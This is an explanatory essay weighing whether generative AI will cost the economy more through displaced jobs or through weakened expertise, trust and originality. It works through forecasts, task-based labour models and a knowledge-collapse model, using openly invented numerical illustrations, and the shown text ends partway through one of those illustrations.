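# Whether AI will change the economy more by weakening trust, expertise and creativity than by displacing jobs

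## The question and the economics needed to answer it

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and analysis on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the public debate about its economic effects is about how many people will lose their jobs, and how soon. A growing number of economists and management researchers think the greater harm may be worse decisions, because people who rely on AI may stop building expertise, stop trusting what they read and produce more similar ideas.

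### A bank that hires fewer analysts

Both camps can cite investment banking. Banks hire graduates as analysts to value companies in spreadsheets and prepare client presentations. Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, said in Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026) that banks are cutting these junior classes by as much as two-thirds. That is a consultant's upper figure, not a count from the banks' records, so it serves better as an example than as a measurement. A bank making a cut of that size might hire 10 analysts a year instead of 30 and have its senior staff check drafts that AI writes.

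A machine now does work for which the bank would have hired twenty graduates a year. The bank dismisses nobody, so it has no layoffs to announce.

The bank also does less training. "Banking is an apprenticeship business," Patnaik said. Adams (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, argues that an analyst's salary has always paid for both this year's spreadsheets and the development of a senior banker ten years later. The ten analysts the bank still hires may also learn less if they spend their time tidying AI drafts instead of building valuations from scratch and having their mistakes pointed out.

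Then there is a risk to decisions. A senior banker with a dozen drafts to check in an evening may pass one that treats a one-off sale as regular income, and the client pays too much for a company. This is only a risk. One bank chief executive told Adams that AI tools already do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, and if that is right the client may get better advice than before. Another told him that if AI made each analyst twice as productive he would hire twice as many. (Adams coaches applicants for these jobs, so he has some stake in which of the two the industry listens to.)

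### The terms

Job displacement means the loss of paid work because a machine now does the tasks, whether an employer lays people off or never hires them. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of a supermarket where four kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee watches over the kiosks. Suppose the shop serves 120 customers an hour either way. Its labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, rises from 30 customers to 120, and three jobs are gone. Higher productivity therefore doesn't show whether workers are better or worse off, because that depends on whether the shop or another business finds work for the three.

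AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. It does not measure job losses, and it does not closely match actual use. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on exposure but low on use, according to a review of labour-market research by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

Decision quality is how good choices are given what could have been known, based on how often they are right and how much harm the errors do. A bank that lends to a factory has not decided badly just because the factory later burns down, but it has if it made the loan because nobody noticed that an AI summary left out the factory's debts.

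Textbooks, manuals and procedures hold codified knowledge, such as the formula for valuing a company from its future cash flows. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down, such as an experienced analyst's sense that a founder's sales forecast is too optimistic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge more readily while making tacit knowledge more useful, which would leave new graduates more exposed than experienced workers. But AI can also learn some tacit knowledge. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), an essay on AI and how people become experts, cites a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which an AI assistant learned the best agents' tacit knowledge from records of their work and passed it on to newcomers through its suggestions.

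Expertise is the ability to handle hard or unusual cases, including spotting when a plausible answer is wrong. Anyone who checks AI output needs some of it. Verification cost is the time and money needed to check whether work is right, and it can stay high even when the work is nearly always right. As Tawil notes, a model that works 99 percent of the time may still leave people checking all of its output. Suppose the bank's AI writes 100 memos, one contains a serious mistake, and each takes 20 minutes to check. The bank spends about 33 hours to catch one error, which is worthwhile only if the error would have cost more than the checking. A busy banker will also start to skim after 60 clean memos. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes that the checker needs the same knowledge the AI was supposed to replace,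 and that checking sometimes uses up all the time saved.

Instead of checking, people often rely on a costly signal, an action that shows quality because it is harder for low-quality people, or sellers of low-quality goods, to take. A job application written for one particular employer used to work this way, since a half-interested applicant would not spend an evening writing one. Once AI can write one in a minute, the employer learns much less from it, even if the application is better.

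An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Training creates many externalities. A bank that trains an analyst pays for it, but if she leaves for a rival, the rival benefits, so every bank has a reason to train too few people, even without AI. The Brookings essay argues that AI makes this worse. A firm that can get junior work done cheaply stops hiring juniors and counts on recruiting seniors later, but if every firm in the industry does this, there will be nobody to recruit. Adams describes a similar problem within a single firm, where the chief executive who replaces analysts in 2027 may be gone by 2037, when the shortage arrives, leaving a successor to deal with it.

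The last distinction concerns time. A level effect is a one-time change in output, and a growth effect is a change in how fast output grows. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built a mathematical model in which automating entry-level tasks produces an immediate gain but can lower long-run growth, because the next generation picks up fewer skills. Even a small growth effect overtakes a large level effect if it lasts. Suppose AI raises output by 5 percent once and also cuts annual growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. The economy is ahead of where it would have been for about 25 years and behind in every year after that. (The numbers are invented, and a great deal hangs on whether the real growth effect is negative at all.)

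### What "mainly" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI will mainly cost jobs or mainly cost judgement are sometimes answering different questions.

"Mainly" could mean the largest loss of output or welfare, in which case transfers don't count as losses. If the bank's client overpays by $20 million, the seller gains $20 million, and the economy loses only to the extent that the company's new owners run it less well. Similarly, part of the wages the 20 graduates lose goes to others as profit or lower fees. The lost output is what the graduates would have produced in the months they are idle, or the difference in what they produce if they take jobs that use less of their ability. Welfare losses also include distress and depend on who bears them.

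The question could also be read as being about which loss comes first. In the bank, the graduates lose out in the first year, and the shortage of senior bankers comes perhaps a decade later. The Brookings essay describes an even longer lag for new ideas, in which people may notice the productivity boom in five years and a slowdown in fundamental discoveries 30 years after that.

"Mainly" can also refer to the loss that falls on most people. Suppose that, leaving transfers aside, displacement costs one million people $50,000 each, while bad advice and wasted checking cost 150 million people $400 each. The second loss is larger in total, at $60 billion compared with $50 billion, and falls on far more people. Yet almost anyone would rather lose $400 than $50,000, and a welfare measure that gives extra weight to hardship could easily rank the lost jobs first. So the answer can depend on how "mainly"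 is read, and it can also differ between the next five years and the next thirty.

### Why lost jobs are easier to count

Statistical agencies and payroll companies track employment monthly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could publish results in August 2026 that ran through June. Using data from firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused this gap, but the monthly data let them track it as it widened.

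Nobody publishes a monthly count of bad decisions. If a company makes an acquisition in 2026 because of a faulty analysis, it may not write the purchase off until 2030, when the loss could also be blamed on interest rates, a new competitor or a change of management. It is even harder to detect the loss when an expert never gets trained. The Brookings essay describes two hypothetical junior analysts who hand in indistinguishable memos, one written with a lot of AI help and one without. Anyone who counts memos will rate the AI user as more productive, but will miss that the slower analyst is learning to spot a flawed argument in a partner's draft ten years later.

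Headline productivity figures can mislead too. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares two American measures over the year to early 2026. Labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. Total factor productivity, the output not accounted for by extra labour and equipment, grew by 0.07 percent after adjustment for how intensively firms used their existing workers and machines. Someone who saw only the labour figure could mistake it for evidence of an AI boom.

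The Brookings review calls the wider problem "streetlamp bias": research clusters where data already exist, and neglected topics might point to different conclusions. On this question, most of the data concern jobs, and even those data are patchy. The review notes, for example, that companies have a motive to blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

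The argument about lost expertise needs testing too. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026), the companion to the first essay, concedes that the cost "does not show up in any of the numbers we watch", which makes the claim as hard to refute as to confirm. Researchers could look for effects they can measure sooner, such as how many errors people make with AI on tasks that have known answers, or how well they work once the tool is gone.

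### AI in December 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that it scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Ordinary office work has been harder to automate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65 percent. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, among them the two strongest available, met the group's standard for an employee. Estimates of how widely AI is used vary with who is surveyed and how firms are weighted. The U.S. Census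 Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using it at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share of firms at 18 percent, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in late 2025. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary from Stanford University, cites a survey of executives in which the share of employees using AI was over 80 percent, and adds that most firms with AI still use it narrowly or seldom.

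Many of the experiments on AI and work used models from 2023 to 2025, and evidence in this field becomes outdated quickly. In April 2026 Tawil listed results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as one reason to think that AI's success at coding might be an aberration. By September GPT-6 Astra was scoring 99.9 percent on the test. A 2023 experiment in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers probably overstates how often they would meet a wrong answer today, but it may well understate how readily they would follow one, since people tend to check less when a source is usually right. Findings about how often models fail are likely more outdated than findings about how people behave around them.

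### The positions

Tawil sorts the debate over AI and jobs into three camps: the alarmed, the excited and the patient. Both axes of his map concern the workforce, so it leaves out the view that losing expertise, trust and originality will do more harm than losing jobs.

Alarmed observers, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expect AI to take over much of white-collar work within about a decade, with too few new jobs to make up for the loss. According to the two Brookings essays, today's gains draw on expertise people built before AI existed, and firms and schools are no longer replacing it. Optimists think AI can create more work than it destroys. The investor Marc Andreessen considers this almost certain, while the economist David Autor considers it possible if people use the technology well. Others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash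 Kapoor, are more patient and expect the large effects to take decades.

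## The case that job loss will be the main effect

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of AI job losses in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In one future he described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), doctors can cure cancer and the economy grows by 10 percent a year instead of falling into a depression, but a fifth of people have no job.

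Dario Amodei's wording on job loss has shifted. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", and Tawil quotes him as ready to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. By May he sounded calmer. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, people do the other 10 percent, and that part grows until it fills their time. But he added that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and might cause a big disruption (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In June he again suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

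Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted a much faster change. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 11 February 2026, he said that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027, as ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026) reports. February looks too soon, because Epoch AI found that no model yet meets its standard for an employee. Suleyman was also predicting the automation of tasks, which would not necessarily eliminate the jobs.

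Later that month Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a story about how the losses might spread. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". It takes the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and American shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak. One company has cut its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raised its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs have fallen, but workers have lost $30 million a year in pay, so they buy less. Other companies then sell less and cut staff in turn, spending part of the savings on more AI. Citrini Research calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that statisticians count but that never reaches households as money to spend.

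Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. His main objection, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, is that the spiral needs wages to collapse and profits to go unspent, whereas owners normally spend, reinvest or pay tax on their profits. This is a good argument against the crash but a weaker one against the job losses, because total spending could hold up while the money goes to data centres and shareholders instead of office staff.

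### What the forecasts assume

Tawil breaks the alarmed view of AI and jobs into three premises: AI will soon be able to do most white-collar work, employers will quickly choose it over people, and too few new jobs will follow.

People who expect AI to displace many jobs can cite GDPval, an OpenAI test of real work tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. But the test provides written instructions for each task, while workers often have to find out what the client wants first.

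On the second premise, AI appeals to employers because it can cost less than workers. Top American lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, and employers don't have to buy health insurance for software. Tawil adds that new firms built around AI could take customers from older ones, which would then have to cut staff to compete.

The third premise is the one most economists dispute.

### How automation removes and creates jobs

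Economists usually think of a job as a bundle of tasks. An employer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a comparison between a worker's wage per unit of output and a machine's cost per unit of output. When AI gets better or cheaper, some tasks move from people to machines, and the same output then takes fewer hours of human work.

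That isn't the end of it, because cheaper output also sells better. Suppose 100 accountants prepare 10,000 sets of accounts a year at $1,000 each. Software takes over the data entry, and each accountant can now prepare 125 sets instead of 100, a productivity rise of 25 percent. Each set needs 20 percent less labour, and competition brings the price down by 20 percent, to $800. (This treats the software as free and labour as the only cost.)

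What happens to the accountants depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

| Elasticity of demand | Sets of accounts sold | Accountants needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11,180 | 89 | down 11% |
| 1 | 12,500 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 15,625 | 125 | up 25% |

Employment ends up at its old level times 1.25^(e − 1), where e is the elasticity of demand. The same software can therefore shrink a profession where elasticity is below one and enlarge another where it is above one. Farming is the standard example of low elasticity. People don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much, so farm employment collapsed as productivity rose. The effect on law is harder to predict. Tawil isn't sure that firms would litigate twice as much if lawyers charged half as much.

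Automation can also create new tasks. Someone has to check the software's entries, and accountants may start advising small shops that could never afford them before. If this work needs 11 accountants, employment returns to 100 even in the first row of the table. Such additions have been large in the past. According to Tawil, three in five jobs held in 2018 were in lines of work that nobody had in 1940.

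### When AI can do the new tasks too

Employment rose in the last row of the table only because people had to prepare the extra 5,625 sets. Now suppose that AI can prepare a complete set for $100. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise a hundredfold to a million sets, but the profession needs hardly any accountants. An accountant who kept working could charge no more than $100 a set, so she would earn $12,500 a year for preparing 125 sets, which is too little to live on.

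AI could also do the checking and the advising. Citrini Research concedes that for two centuries technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but adds: "Every new job, however, required a human to perform it." In its scenario, displaced programmers can't move into managing AI because AI already does that.

Workers can also cost less than AI. Flight points out that automating most white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than firms use now. If that demand made computing cost more than a worker for some tasks, employers would keep the worker. This would slow job loss for as long as chips and electricity were scarce.

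People can also move to work that AI can't do, and Korinek and colleagues tried to estimate how that move might unfold between now and 2030. In their model, AI affects only what they call cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff). Other work becomes more valuable as office work gets cheaper, because a company that can design buildings for almost nothing still needs electricians to wire them. But a software engineer can't become an electrician in a month, so unemployment builds up while people change occupations.

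They ran three scenarios and did not assign a probability to any of them. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the substantial one, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 4 percent, about what the median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults imply. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Overall unemployment is nearly 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That is within Amodei's range, which only the extreme scenario reaches.

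Output in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If the economy would otherwise have produced 100, with 60 going to workers, it now produces 132, and workers get 45 percent of that, or about 59. As a group they earn roughly what they would have earned anyway. Owners of capital get about 73 instead of 40. So even here the economy as a whole gains, and anyone who calls job loss the main harm has to be counting who loses and how badly, not total output. (The model leaves out Citrini Research's spiral, in which falling demand causes further job losses, so it can't show whether that would happen. It also leaves out advances in robotics.)

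### Why lost skill would matter less

The forecasters say much less about deskilling than about income, but their premises imply that little is lost when people get worse at a job that AI does better than they do.

Suppose an insurer has 20 claims assessors who settle 50,000 claims a year and get 5 percent of them wrong. AI gets 3 percent wrong, so the insurer keeps two assessors to check its work and lets 18 go. Suppose also that two assessors with well-practiced skills would catch 1,000 of the AI's 1,500 errors, but two whose skills have declined catch only 500. At $400 an error, the lost skill costs $200,000 a year. The 18 dismissed assessors, who each earned $60,000 a year, lose a total of $1.08 million a year in pay. If the AI improves until it gets only 0.3 percent of claims wrong, the lost skill costs only $20,000 a year, but the 18 assessors are still out of work.

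This argument has two weak points. As with the bank's graduates, much of the lost pay is a transfer rather than lost output. The remaining errors may also be the expensive ones. If the 50 errors that a more skilled checker would have caught are unusual cases costing $40,000 each, the lost skill costs $2 million a year, which is more than the lost pay.

The argument also needs AI to be better than people at the hard cases, and human expertise still matters a lot today. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that users who know their field succeed more often with the company's AI model, Claude, and recover better when it goes wrong, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. People who expect displacement can accept that this is true in 2026, because their claim is about future models that need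 less correcting.

People who make this case fear that workers will lose income, and with it the bargaining power that comes from being needed. An insurance assessor who is hard to replace can ask for a raise or refuse a bad shift. Amodei extends the point to politics, telling Axios that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) describes a country with 10 percent unemployment in which professions no longer need the expertise they once did, and treats this as a problem of broken careers and family finances. It warns that retraining and help with job searches might not bring back full employment if AI became a general substitute for labour.

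Job losses could do great harm without being enormous. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, the columnist Ezra Klein doubts that mass unemployment is coming, but suggests that 8 million displaced workers might be harder to deal with than 80 million. Displacing 80 million would force the government to act, as the pandemic did. By contrast, competition from China eliminated around 2 million US jobs by the best estimates, and the towns that lost them got very little help.

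### Tasks, motives and failed predictions

Many labour economists think the forecasters are too quick to infer job losses from AI's ability to do individual tasks. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to do together. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* applies this to radiologists, who read scans but also compare them with a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. McCrory likewise found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task.

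But employment can fall without any job becoming fully automatic. In the first row of the table, 11 of the 100 accountants lost their jobs after software took over a fifth of the work. Junior staff may be more exposed, because their tasks, such as reviewing documents, are often the easiest to separate from the rest. So the objection is a good reason to doubt that whole professions will vanish by 2027, but how many people they employ will still depend on how much more clients buy and who does the new work.

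The forecasters also have products to sell. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* notes that Suleyman's company makes Copilot, one of the most widely used AI tools at work, and a prediction that AI will soon do most office tasks is good advertising for it. Amodei answers the charge that he is hyping his own technology by saying that sceptics should ask, "Well, what if they're right?" He has also floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from use of their models, which he says is not in his economic interest. His incentives seem mixed, since frightening forecasts may attract customers but also invite regulation. McCrory, who works for Amodei's company, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. A commercial interest is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast more likely.

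People have long predicted that machines would replace workers. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. But the number of consultant radiologists in Britain rose 48 percent, from 3,318 in 2015 to 4,923 in 2024, according to UnHerd.

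Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1985, but people alarmed about job loss can fairly reply that today's machines do far more. Hinton's forecast is harder for them to defend, because AI did become good at reading scans. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists grew, partly because the population was ageing. Amodei likewise infers whom employers will need from what AI can do. UnHerd accuses Hinton and Citrini Research of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. That is unfair to Citrini Research, whose scenario includes new work but assumes AI will do most of it.

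New jobs can also take a long time to help workers. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause. Hand-weavers lost work and pay as the mechanised loom spread.

Unemployment in the United States was 4.2 percent in June 2026, which is evidence against the short end of Amodei's original range of one to five years but much weaker evidence against the long end. Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes after 2027, so a calm labour market in 2026 fits both the modest path and the early part of the extreme one.

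## The case that lost trust, expertise and originality will cost more

People who expect mass job loss think it matters little if workers get worse at tasks that AI does better. The opposing argument starts with the workers who keep their jobs. Take a pension fund that picks shares with the help of its own analysts:

1. AI makes plausible work cheap. A note on a company that used to take an analyst a week now takes her a day.
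2. The analysts put in less effort, because the AI's draft is usually good enough.
3. After some years, fewer of them can tell whether a note is right.
4. A few notes turn out badly, and the fund's managers start to discount all of them, including the careful ones.
5. Since the analysts all use the same few AI models, their recommendations grow more alike.
6. The fund invests less well, even though its analysts write five times as many notes and look more productive than ever.

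Hardly anyone disputes that AI has made drafts quick to produce, but the rest of the argument relies on assumptions. An analyst who saves four days on a note might work just as hard and spend the time on something more useful, such as visiting the company's factories. Whether her judgment gets worse is a question for experiments on skill. There is at least a reason to expect analysts' notes to become more alike. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, an early paper on the subject, points out that language models tend to produce output near the centre of their training data.

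The step about trust is awkward because the fund can suffer from too little trust, when managers discount even the good notes, or from too much, when they accept bad ones without checking and lose money. Both problems can occur in the same firm, but they need opposite remedies.

The last step requires the largest assumption. The fund's returns could rise even as its analysts got worse and their notes became more alike, provided the AI improved faster than the analysts declined. People who expect mass job loss believe AI will improve that quickly, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it will.

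### Spending an inheritance of expertise

Niam Yaraghi, a university professor who wrote both Brookings essays on AI and expertise, begins with evidence that seems to weaken his case for worrying about beginners. In the study of customer service agents, AI raised the productivity of novices by 34 percent and did very little for the most experienced agents.

Yaraghi replies that customer service is mostly information retrieval, where the hard part is finding an answer that already exists in the firm's records. Experts matter most when no record contains the answer, as when a doctor sees a patient whose symptoms fit no usual pattern. He argues that AI lets beginners use experts' knowledge without becoming experts themselves. He calls today's experts "a stock, not a flow", meaning a supply that is not being replenished.

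A profession can lose expertise for a long time before anyone notices. Suppose it has 1,000 experts who each work at that level for 20 years, so 50 retire every year and 50 juniors replace them. If only 25 juniors a year now reach that level, there will be 950 experts after two years and 500 after 20.

Schools faced a milder version of this problem when pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s and 1980s. They settled on teaching arithmetic by hand first, so that pupils could recognise a wrong answer. In the companion essay, Yaraghi gives three reasons to think AI will be harder to fit into teaching. AI can give wrong answers confidently, while a calculator gets arithmetic right. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out that a problem calls for subtraction, but AI does that step too. Pupils are also more tempted to skip writing an essay than to skip doing a sum.

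AI could also be the best tutor most students have ever had. Yaraghi accepts this in principle but, speaking as one professor about his own courses, says his students ask for the solution rather than a hint and would abandon a tool that refused to give it. His remedies include exams and periods of professional training without AI, and he wants governments to buy tutoring software that makes students do the thinking. David Autor is more hopeful that high-level judgement will stay valuable as routine knowledge work becomes less so. A reply to him in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, agrees that senior people will still need judgement, but warns that the loss of routine work may mean nobody acquires it.

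One of Yaraghi's own comparisons suggests a milder outcome. Early computers had so little memory that programmers had to write very efficient code. When hardware became cheap, most programmers stopped learning how. "Code is fine. Programs run," he writes, and it is hard to argue that cheap computing made the world poorer. Judgement may be different because users notice slow software, but a client may not notice a badly drafted contract until it ends in a lawsuit.

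Yaraghi does not put a figure on the loss, so his essays can't show that it is larger than the loss from displacement.

### Work that turns into checking

IKEA's customer service bot now deals with nearly three-quarters of the customers who use it. The company laid off none of its 8,500 call-centre workers. It retrained them, partly to sell interior design by video and partly to take the calls that the bot can't resolve. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, sees the same change in newspapers and software teams. In 2023 Norway's largest newspaper, VG, published an AI summary reporting that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland, when he had posed as a Viking for a photographer. At the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before it appears.

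This takes a lot of time. In a poll of more than 2,000 American workers that Trattner cites, 57 percent of managers said they had fixed or redone work because a colleague had leaned too heavily on AI, and 77 percent of respondents said they check AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. (These are people's impressions of their own habits, and nobody timed them.)

Trattner thinks the problem becomes dangerous when AI improves. An editor who has found no mistakes for a month keeps reading, "but the eye slides". Suppose 10 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error and an attentive editor catches nine of them, so one gets into print. The AI then improves until only one summary in 1,000 is wrong, but the editor has started to skim and catches only a fifth of the errors. An average of 0.8 errors per 1,000 summaries now get into print, so readers gain almost nothing from a tenfold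 drop in the AI's errors.

Readers are still no worse off than before, even if the editor stops reading altogether. So inattention can waste an improvement in AI, but decisions get worse only if something else changes too. For example, the remaining errors might do more harm than the old ones, or the editor might no longer be able to manage when the tool fails. American regulators were worried about the second danger in 2013, when they urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because relying on autopilot had eroded their skills.

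### A loss that comes before the job goes

Some programmers on a software team that Trattner describes now find their work boring. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, gives a reason why the possibility of automation might reduce the value of a job even if the employer never automates it. In his model, people like both producing something useful and knowing that it would not exist without them. The second satisfaction shrinks once everyone knows that a machine could do the work.

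Suppose a subtitler accepts $30 an hour, though she would want $34 for equally hard work in which her own contribution made no difference. A company then demonstrates a machine that can do the job for $32 an hour. The subtitler now wants $34, because the job can be done without her. Her employer therefore has a reason to replace her, which it didn't have when she accepted $30. The developer can charge almost $34 an hour for a machine that costs $32 to run, even though society was getting the same subtitles for $30 before. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable and still lower welfare. If a contract already pays the subtitler more than the least she would accept, she bears part of the loss.

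The size of this effect is unclear. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) reports a study of 20 European countries in which the number of industrial robots rose by an average of 389 percent between 2005 and 2020. An increase of that size was associated with a 3.5 percent fall in how meaningful workers found their jobs. That fall is fairly small, and the study covers robots that firms installed, not ones that workers had only heard about. Gans also counts the satisfaction workers lose when a machine shows that they are easier to replace than they believed, and not everyone would call learning the truth a harm.

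### The mathematics of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most complete version of the argument. Its model divides knowledge into general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as the symptoms of one patient. A doctor who puts effort into a hard case learns about her patient, and also learns a little about the disease that other doctors can use. That addition to general knowledge is an externality because it doesn't help her with the case in front of her, so doctors put in less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

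In each period everyone has to estimate a general fact and a fact about their own case. An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error, measures how good an estimate is. An estimate with precision z is right with probability P(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In slightly simplified notation, a person's payoff is

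U = g·P(X) + (1 − g)·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

Here X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, Y is the precision of what the person knows about her own case, and e is her effort. The exponent α is a constant above 1, so each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the one before. The weight g is the value of getting only the general fact right. Getting only her own case right is worth nothing, which is a strong assumption.

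Effort produces two signals. The private one adds k·e to what the person knows about her own case. AI advice of accuracy a adds to the same total:

Y = Y₀ + k·e + a

The public signal adds m·e to the community's knowledge, and a community of n people pools these small contributions into m·n·e. Meanwhile the world changes, and old knowledge goes out of date at a rate D. The stock of general knowledge in the next period, X′, follows from

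1/X′ = 1/(X + m·n·e) + D

People raise their effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings them:

(1 − g)·P(X)·k·p(Y) = e^(α − 1)

where p is the slope of P. Since P(X) is on the left, people try harder when general knowledge is good, because there is more they can do with what they learn about their own case. But p(Y) falls as Y rises, so accurate AI advice makes them try less. The benefit to everyone else doesn't appear in the condition at all.

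Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. When general knowledge, X, is nearly gone, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge is lost.

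In that case the economy has a tipping point. A community that starts with general knowledge above that point settles at a high level, and one that starts below it falls to zero. Better AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet at a critical accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that beyond that accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at the start. With an elasticity below 4 there is no such sudden drop, but general knowledge still declines as AI improves, and welfare still approaches zero as AI's accuracy grows without limit.

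### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up to show how the equations work and do not come from Acemoglu and colleagues. Let the elasticity be 5 (so α = 1.2), g = 0, Y₀ = 1, D = 0.1, k = 6.75 and m·n = 33.7. Without AI, the stock of general knowledge stays at 5 because people add 5 each period, exactly replacing what goes out of date, since 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5.

When AI with an accuracy of 1 arrives, people get both facts right 85 percent of the time in the first period, up from 82, while they still have all the general knowledge they inherited. But they add only 1.6 to general knowledge instead of 5, so the stock falls to 4.0 in the next period and keeps falling until it reaches 3.1, when they get both facts right only 80 percent of the time.

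| AI accuracy | Knowledge added each period | Stock of general knowledge | General fact right | Own case right | Both right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 97% | 84% | 82% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 96% | 85% | 82% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 92% | 87% | 80% | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 74% | 89% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 0 |

Each row shows the outcome after the economy settles, for a community that started with a stock of 5. Welfare peaks at an accuracy of about 0.85, and the collapse comes at about 1.58.

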